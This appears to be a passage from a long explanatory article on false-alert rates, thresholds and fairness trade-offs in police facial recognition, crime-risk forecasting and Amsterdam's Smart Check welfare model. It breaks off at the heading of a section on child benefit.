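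The same dispute has arisen in Australia. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial and reported nine incorrect alerts, an error rate of 0.00065% of faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, objects to how police calculated this rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The trial led to 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate, correct alert and there were no other correct alerts, about 3% of alerts were wrong, roughly 5,000 times the rate police reported.

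### A limit that allows thousands of false alerts

In its official guidance for police in England and Wales, the College of Policing defines the false alert rate as the number of people not on the watchlist who trigger a false alert, divided by the number of people who pass through the cameras' field of view. Its other measure of accuracy is the true recognition rate, which is recall. Its key metrics do not include the share of alerts that are wrong.

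The College says experience suggests that the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. In the Met's crowd of 3,147,436, that would allow about 3,150 false alerts, which together with the 2,067 correct ones would make up 60% of all alerts. The Met's actual false alert rate was about 300 times lower than the guide figure. But the 2020 deployment at Oxford Circus would also have met that figure, even though seven of its eight alerts were wrong.

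The limit barely constrains a typical deployment today. On October 15, 2026, the Met's cameras in Croydon scanned 26,052 faces and raised 17 alerts. The guide figure would allow 26 false alerts, so the deployment would have met it even if every alert had been wrong. The figure may have been a reasonable ceiling in March 2022, when the College first published the guidance and the Met's record was much worse. It is still used as a target, including in the Holyhead trial, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*.

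A limit on the error rate per face also does little to limit workload or the number of people stopped, since both grow with the crowd. If a force doubles its deployments at the same error rate, it will stop about twice as many people by mistake. To address this, forces could also limit the share of alerts that are wrong, though at a site with very few wanted people, a single error would exceed that limit.

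### Missed suspects and correct alerts without an arrest

Neither side's figures include recall, the share of people on the watchlist who were flagged when they walked past the cameras. The Met's lists in 2026 mostly had between 17,000 and 19,000 entries, and a deployment usually produced fewer than 20 alerts. At Oxford Circus on July 23, the cameras scanned 50,465 faces against a list of 18,100 and produced 12 alerts, but nobody knows how many people on the list walked past.

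The College's method of sending police staff through the crowd may underestimate how often the cameras miss wanted people. The force can take a clear, recent photo of a member of staff, but it may have only an old one of someone it has been looking for over many years, like a man the cameras found at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival who had been wanted since 2015. A victim waiting for an arrest would need to know how often the cameras miss such people, and a low error rate doesn't show that. Raising the threshold would lower both error rates but let more wanted people through.

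A correct alert means only that the person is on the watchlist. The Met made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, a rate of 46%. In the 2026 log the rate is 52%, and officers took no action after another 37% of alerts, nearly all of them correct. Figures from elsewhere are similar or lower. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records 40 alerts, none of them false, and 13 arrests from four deployments in Manchester city centre between December 2025 and January 2026.

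Many of these alerts concern people who must obey court orders. At the 2025 Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions. The other 27 stops still counted as correct under the police definition, and the police would say that checking compliance is part of their job. But people who hear that 99.5% of alerts are correct may think nearly all of them catch a wanted criminal. Big Brother Watch complains that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's totals are consistent with this but don't prove it, because officers may decide not to arrest someone who is wanted.

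Arrests are also a poor measure of what the cameras add, because police might have found the person anyway. During the railway trial, officers made 13 arrests without any facial match, and four people turned out to be wanted by other forces. But the Croydon cameras found a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, which suggests that ordinary policing was unlikely to catch her.

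Neither error rate includes any harm to people whom the cameras scan without flagging, because both treat a scan that raises no alert as harmless. The Met scanned about 3,300 faces for each arrest in 2024–25, and the Western Australian police about 11,300. The deepest disagreement is over whether being scanned is a harm at all. The police point out that the system deletes an unmatched face at once. Big Brother Watch says it treats millions of innocent people as suspects, and Civil Liberties Australia objects to scanning people without reasonable suspicion. If these groups are right, even a system that never made a mistake would harm everyone it scanned.

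### Croydon's fall in crime

Supporters could accept all this and answer that the aim is to reduce crime. The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% during the Croydon pilot compared with the same six months a year earlier, and that offences involving violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The pilot could plausibly have contributed, since 61% of the offences for which officers made arrests had taken place in Croydon. Taking local offenders off the street could prevent further crimes, and publicity about the cameras might deter others.

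But the Met compared Croydon only with its own past, not with a similar area without cameras, where crime might also have fallen. It chose Croydon as a crime hotspot, and places chosen when crime is unusually high often improve without any intervention. It also cited the success of earlier deployments in Croydon, so cameras may already have been in use during the comparison period.

The cameras ran for about 100 hours, just over 2% of the six-month pilot, based on 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes. Whenever they were on, specialist and neighbourhood officers were also on the street. British Transport Police also saw crime fall during its operations, although its cameras had not found any wanted people. It attributed the fall to wider policing and the presence of more officers. To separate the effect of the cameras from that of the officers in Croydon, the Met would have to send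 the same number of officers to comparable places with and without cameras. The Met has said that its next annual report will include information on the pilot.

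## Where the threshold is set: searches of police photo databases

The Metropolitan Police publishes the threshold for its live cameras. British police also use a much larger system to identify people in existing pictures, and the Home Office and police chiefs have refused to disclose its threshold. In 2024 the chiefs raised the threshold because the software returned wrong matches far more often for some groups than for others. A month later they lowered it because forces were getting fewer leads.

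In retrospective facial recognition, police compare a picture of an unknown person, usually from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Software from Cognitec scores the photos for similarity and returns those above the threshold as candidates. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, a trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

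A wrong candidate does little harm to the person in the CCTV picture, but it puts people whose photos are in the database at risk. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that large numbers of these people had never been charged with a crime.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Lowering a threshold means fewer missed cases but more wrong flags, so the right level depends on the cost ratio. Let *p* be the probability that a flag would be right, C_FP the cost of a false accusation and C_FN the cost of a missed case. An operator that raises the flag is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. An operator that stays silent misses a real case with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

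(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on either.

| Judgement | Calculation | Flag when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A miss is ten times worse | 1 ÷ (1 + 10) | 9% |
| Both errors are equally bad | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) | 50% |
| A false accusation is ten times worse | 10 ÷ (10 + 1) | 91% |

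An operator with a 9% threshold is willing to accuse ten innocent people to catch one more offender. With a 91% threshold, it is willing to let ten offenders go to spare one innocent person, which is the ratio in the jurist William Blackstone's maxim.

The rule needs a true probability, but a face-matching score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photos show the same person. That chance also depends on the quality of the pictures, the size of the database and how often the person police are looking for is in it. Police who set a threshold without knowing these things don't know how many more false matches they are accepting for each missed match they avoid.

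### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the Cognitec software, and the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers used photos of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They searched for these faces among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photos, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer's own photo was in the collection for 3,513 searches and missing for another 3,914, in which any candidate above the threshold was therefore wrong.

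The first set of searches gives recall. The second gives a false positive rate, which here means the share of searches for someone outside the collection that returned anyone. This per-search rate does not give the chance that a particular person in the database will be flagged.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
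| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Choosing a threshold implies a judgment about how many wrong results are as bad as one missed match, and these figures can be used to estimate that number. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more of the right people and adds 2 searches with a wrong result. Lowering it to 0.80 finds 16 more and adds 25 wrong results, lowering it to 0.75 finds 5 more and adds 104, and lowering it to 0.70 finds 3 more and adds 195. Anyone who prefers 0.70 to 0.75 is therefore treating one missed match as at least as bad as about 65 wrong results. That number is higher if most of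 the people police search for are not in the database.

The Home Office says that at the threshold police use, the software finds the right photo in over 99% of searches when the database contains one. In the laboratory's test, this rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower. The police threshold is therefore probably in the range where false positives were common and unequal.

At 0.80 the rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but most of that gap came from Black women. The rate was 0.4% for Black men, 0.1% for white women and zero for white men. Among Asian people it was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though that difference was not statistically significant. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

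Press coverage stressed that the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women. The rates were 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. The ratio is uncertain because the margin of error on the 0.1% is as large as the figure itself, which suggests a single wrong result. The ratio falls to 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and to about 5 at 0.70, even though the gap in percentage points is much wider at those thresholds. The gap at 0.80 is still real, since the laboratory tested 60 Black women and the 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points.

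With a gap this large, results above the same score deserve more trust for some groups than for others. Suppose one search in ten is for someone in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, about 99% of the results in searches for white women would be right, compared with about 53% for Black women. If police treat every result alike, they accept far more wrong results for each right one when searching for Black women, without having decided to.

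Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed people of some races more often than others. Recall was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people, with Black men lowest at 83%. These misses harm the victims of offenders the software fails to find. At 0.85, recall was still 97.4%, and the remaining differences in false positives were not statistically significant.

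The National Physical Laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the people police searched for resembled the people they arrest. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used. With no threshold, every search for someone outside the collection returned a wrong candidate, and 4% of the top wrong candidates were Black women. With a threshold of 0.70, only 13% of these searches returned a wrong candidate, but 9% of the top wrong candidates were Black women. The threshold therefore raised Black women's share of the errors but reduced the number wrongly returned from about 4 per 100 searches to about 1. The number of white men fell much more, from 47 to about 4.

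None of these rates applies directly to police work. The real database is about a hundred times larger, and every extra photo is another chance of a false match. If each photo carried the same independent risk, a false positive rate of 2.7% against 180,000 photos would become 94% against 19 million. The real rate can't have been that high at the police setting, because barely half of all searches at the time returned anyone. The volunteers' photos were also mostly sharp, whereas CCTV stills are often blurry.

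### From 56% to 14% and back

The laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Police chiefs learned of them in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, according to council documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

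According to the documents, the change greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now returned results of limited benefit. The council reversed the decision the following month.

Its measure of effectiveness was the share of searches that produced a candidate, whether or not it was the right person. Wrong candidates count towards that share, just as fireworks counted towards ShotSpotter's performance rate in New York. To judge how much the higher threshold had hurt searches, the chiefs needed to know how many of the lost candidates were correct, which the figures they relied on don't show.

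The council's higher threshold is also undisclosed, so the laboratory's results are only a rough guide to its effect. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of the correct matches. In police use, three quarters of the searches that had returned someone stopped doing so. One explanation is that most of the lost candidates were wrong, so forces lost little of value. The other is that real crime-scene pictures score much lower than the volunteers' photos, so a high threshold discards many correct matches. That would justify the complaint, but it would also mean that the 99% recall figure does not describe real searches. Both explanations could be partly true.

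Some evidence supports the second explanation. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports a Scottish review that found many custody images from 2019 to 2024 too poor for facial recognition. Police could settle the matter by rerunning searches at both thresholds for a sample of old cases in which they later identified the person, and counting the right and wrong candidates.

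The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. Ministers had known since October 2024, but the data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard only the week before publication. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### How much a wrong candidate costs

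Police defend a low threshold on the grounds that a wrong candidate does little harm. They say that search results are intelligence rather than evidence, that two people look at each match, and that the investigator has to find something else that supports it. Rejecting a wrong candidate takes an operator a few seconds, while a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. On those assumptions, even a ratio of 65 to 1 could be reasonable. Forces could also point out that, as of November 2025, they had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches.

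In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design". They speak for the elected officials who oversee police forces in England and Wales. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is limited evidence that no one was harmed, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. Police in the United States have arrested the wrong person after searches of this kind.

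The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. They found that some investigators did not know the results were only intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. Some "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

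These findings matter for the threshold because the case for a low one assumes that the human checks work. If the checks sometimes fail, C_FP is higher than the police supposed, and the threshold should be higher too. "A small number of cases" doesn't give a failure rate, and the checks may well catch nearly every wrong candidate, but police may be unable to tell. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of the same inspection, says that forces do not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

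CaraComp also reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. If the police chiefs counted matches in the same way, searches now return a possible match more than five times as often as they did under the higher threshold, and more often than before the chiefs raised it.

A more accurate algorithm could ease the dilemma because it can reduce both kinds of error, while changing the threshold reduces one and increases the other. Police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software although the company had a version 5.9 with a newer algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the Idemia algorithm says it has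 settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups, but also that police may change the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". Forces that want more leads could therefore ask for a lower threshold again, unless the facial recognition law announced in the government's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) prevents it.

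### Ratios chosen in advance: Philadelphia and Durham

Some agencies have stated how much worse one kind of error is than the other before building the system. Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, made this a standard step in his work on forecasting crime. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (2009), Berk, Sherman and colleagues used more than 60,000 cases from Philadelphia's probation and parole department to forecast who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. The department, which would have to act on the forecasts, judged that missing someone who would be charged was ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone who would not.

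The choice of how to weigh the two errors determined whether the forecast was useful. Murder is so rare, even among people on probation, that hardly anyone's risk comes near 50%. A model that treated both errors as equally bad would have flagged only people above that level, which is almost nobody. If missing a killer counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 9%. The model then flags some of the future killers, but most of the people it flags will never kill anyone.

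Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, took a similar approach with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which it built with researchers at Cambridge. HART sorted people under arrest into high, moderate or low risk of reoffending within two years. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) calls an overestimate of someone's risk a cautious error and an underestimate a dangerous error. The force's senior officers preferred cautious errors, and the developers tuned the model to make roughly two of them for every dangerous one. The force accepted more errors overall so that fewer would be dangerous.

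Durham's two-to-one ratio compares how many errors of each kind the model makes, whereas the threshold rule compares how bad each kind is. If a dangerous error is twice as bad as a cautious one, an operator following the rule would flag anyone whose risk exceeded 33%. The number of errors of each kind would also depend on how many people had risks just above or below that line, so a force using a 33% threshold could make five cautious errors for each dangerous one, or only one.

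Neither ratio means much without knowing what happens to the people flagged. In Philadelphia, a high-risk forecast was meant to guide how closely the department supervised someone already on probation or parole. In Durham, moderate-risk suspects could join a programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it, while those rated high risk could not. Someone wrongly rated high risk could therefore lose the chance to avoid a criminal record. Each wrong flag could do more harm in Durham than in Philadelphia, even though Durham's two-to-one ratio looks gentler than Philadelphia's ten to one.

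## Fairness measures that conflict: Amsterdam's welfare check

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted wrongful investigations to fall evenly on different groups of applicants, and it tested the model against that standard before using it on real people. It stopped the project after a live pilot in which the model treated groups unevenly and did no better than caseworkers. The city also let journalists test the model, which is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few systems used by public bodies have been independently evaluated. The Amsterdam figures show that the same model can look biased against foreigners by one measure and against Dutch citizens by another.

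### From application to investigation

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint project by three news organisations. A city policy adviser said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

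The city wanted Smart Check to take over the initial screening of applicants from caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since recipients have to repay any money they were not entitled to, rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

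The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff could see what raised a score. If the score was above 0.56, the application went to an investigator, who checked whether it was worth pursuing. A second investigator then examined it, and a third employee made the final decision.

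The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The outcome label, "investigation-worthy", recorded city employees' judgement and did not mean that anyone had committed fraud. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports' account of its tests. If employees had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could learn the same bias, and tests using the same label would count some of its mistaken flags as correct.

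Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating the national childcare benefits scandal and what had happened in Rotterdam. From 2018 to 2021, Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with a model that the consultancy Accenture had built from 315 variables and known fraud cases. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that struggling mothers from abroad were among the people the model rated the highest risks. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, reports that Rotterdam investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

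### One model, four comparisons

Amsterdam first tried Smart Check on applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
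| Wrong share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on three of these measures. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so someone who compared only hit rates would conclude that the model was biased against them.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that each group should bear an equal share of that burden. It thought that comparing the share of flags that were wrong focused too narrowly on efficiency. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) similarly argues that staff should compare false positives if an intervention can hurt people. It adds that dividing by the whole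 group is practical because an operator needs to know only how many people it wrongly flagged and how many it checked, not how many cases it missed.

Dividing by the whole group also made the gap look smaller. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants whose paperwork did not warrant investigation, they were 70% more likely. The two figures differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. The published rates imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants.

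Even a perfect result on the city's measure would have left a gap in false positive rates. If the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged had fallen to 13.7%, their false positive rate would still have been 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants with correct applications would have had good reason to object, even though the city would have met its standard.

The city's own data scientists had previously chosen a different measure for a model that helped select suspected illegal holiday rentals for inspection. In *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, Davrieux, Roet and colleagues explain that they compared false positive rates for the same reason, to avoid burdening people with needless investigations.

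### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A dispute about American courts prompted much of the research on conflicting fairness measures. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups, and both claims were accurate.

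Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings follow from each other when base rates differ. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The proof rests on one equation, which in the terms used here is:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [wrong share of flags ÷ hit rate] × recall

If two groups have the same hit rate and the same recall but different base rates, the equation gives them different false positive rates. Making the false positive rates equal requires letting the hit rate or the recall differ.

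Suppose a city checks 1,000 people in each of two groups. Group A has 200 incorrect claims and group B has 400. In group A, the model finds 100 of the incorrect claims and wrongly flags another 100 people. The table shows three possible results for group B, each matching group A on two of the three rates.

| | Group A | B with equal hit rate and recall | B with equal recall and false positive rate | B with equal hit rate and false positive rate |
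|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 100 | 200 | 200 | 75 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 200 | 75 | 75 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Wrongly flagged, share of group | 10% | 20% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

If the city equalises hit rate and recall, people in group B with correct claims are almost three times as likely to face a needless investigation as those in group A. If it equalises recall and the false positive rate, flags on group A are much less reliable than flags on group B, and investigators who notice may start taking flags on group B more seriously. If it equalises the hit rate and the false positive rate, the model misses 325 of the 400 incorrect claims in group B, and those claimants may later have to repay the money. None of the three options equalises Amsterdam's chosen measure.

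*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. It considers three conditions. A score should mean the same thing in each group, so that 60% of the people who score 0.6 turn out to be cases whichever group they belong to. People who are cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who are not. All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions is approximately true.

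The proof covers any method of assigning risk scores, including human judgement, so replacing the model with caseworkers would not remove the conflict. It also does not establish which condition to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that decision-makers tend to care more about equal hit rates, while applicants may care more about equal error rates.

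The results depend on the base rates truly differing, which is uncertain in Amsterdam. The 60% and 47% are the shares of applications that employees considered worth investigating. If part of that difference came from employees' suspicions, the true base rates were closer together, and more of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong than the table shows. Calculations that use the same labels could not detect this.

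### Reweighting the training data

When the city analysed its first results in May 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias.

Amsterdam tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. The developers gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had been labelled worth investigating and more to those who had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link in the training data between non-Western nationality and being labelled worth investigating. The developers corrected only for nationality, not for gender or any other characteristic.

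This worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and internal tests showed the model to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced its results in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, a government website that lists public bodies' algorithms. According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, now marks the model as out of use but still lists both advantages.

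Other measures got worse. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. That was predictable, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more often right, and a model that flags only the stronger cases in that group will be right even more often. Parents who cared for children full-time had been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. Lighthouse Reports argues that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, but the proofs only rule out equality on every measure at once. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps together.

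Reweighting can also make a model miss more cases. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested the technique on six types of model and found that it raised the share of missed cases by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points in groups where the outcome was more common. In Amsterdam's data, that would be the non-Dutch group. If the same thing happened there, fewer foreigners would have been investigated, but more would have kept receiving money they later had to repay, which the city had set out to prevent.

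### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model was supposed to flag fewer applicants than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The gaps between groups had also reversed.

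| Who was more often wrongly flagged | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The excess of flags probably arose because more than half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for the real population. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose half of the training cases and 7% of new applications were investigation-worthy, and that scores were accurate probabilities for the training data. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44. Multiplying those odds by 7 ÷ 93 to allow for the lower base rate gives a probability of about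 9%. By the rule in the previous section, flagging at 9% treats a missed case as ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation. Amsterdam had wanted to reduce wrongful investigations, so this would have been close to the opposite of what it intended.

Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed gaps are harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a gender gap of 22% or more in either direction would arise by chance in about one in 13 pilots of that size. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, a gap that large would arise in about one in 200. The gap is also within the limit that the city's data scientists had used for the holiday rental model, a ratio of 1.25 between groups, though that limit applied to false positive rates.

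The comparison with caseworkers is also less certain because accounts of the pilot conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two on the same applicants. If so, a change in who applied could explain some of the difference between the pilot and earlier results.

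Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about a year of further testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

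### What the recipients' council asked for

The people whom Smart Check would score had objected long before the pilot. Amsterdam's Participation Council is a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Because of the council's comments, the developers used fewer variables and excluded those that might cause bias, including age.

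In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate. It then stopped taking part. The first bias results came two months later, so the council was not reacting to them.

Equalising wrongful flags between Dutch and foreign applicants would not have answered the council's objection, since a model could meet that standard exactly and still screen everyone to find a few cases of fraud. The city could reply that the 3% figure counts only fraud, and that the check was also meant to find honest mistakes before they turned into debts. That would address the council's arithmetic, but not its view that the city should not score people in this way at all.

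The council could change what went into the model but had no power to stop it. De Koning doubted the council would ever have supported the project, saying there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said "we distrusted it from the start". She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, heavy paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients.

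The city's handbook, published in May 2022 after the council had withdrawn, recommends that developers choose a definition of fairness together with a representative sample of the people affected. *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on the city research site Open Research Amsterdam, lists Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and credits the council with "valuable input", but does not mention that the council asked the city to end the project.

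City council members also had little say. They learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### Two readings of the decision to stop

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the project shows that governments should not build such systems. Amsterdam had used an explainable model, a human rights assessment, bias tests and outside advice, and the result was still unfair. De Zwart had warned that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in particular postcodes, and that nobody could check every combination. The more basic objection, which would stand even if the pilot had gone better, is that a city should not use data about people's past to judge what they will do.

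Others involved think the test worked. The city checked its caseworkers for bias as well as its model, which few agencies do. It tried the model without consequences before using it on real applicants, and stopped when the live results were poor. Rotterdam, by contrast, scored people for years without such a test. Amsterdam's executive had not rejected algorithms in general. In an October 2023 letter, the City of Amsterdam (2023) called a ban undesirable and unnecessary, despite the risk of bias.

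The case for testing is stronger than the case that no such system could ever work, since one pilot with a badly set threshold cannot show that. But stopping was easier because Smart Check treated groups unevenly and did not find errors more efficiently, so the city had nothing to gain by keeping it. If the model had saved millions while wrongly flagging one group more often, the city would have had to choose between saving money and treating groups equally.

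Stopping Smart Check also meant returning to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the system, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own bias. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

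## What happens after a wrong flag and whether anyone counts it

A wrong flag can lead to a phone call or three months in jail, depending on what the operator does next. The operator may tell the person about the flag, demand proof, stop a payment or make an arrest, hear an appeal, and repair the damage. Operators tend to keep better records of the fraud and suspects they find than of their own mistakes and how long those took to fix.

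### Child benefit stopped over flight bookings

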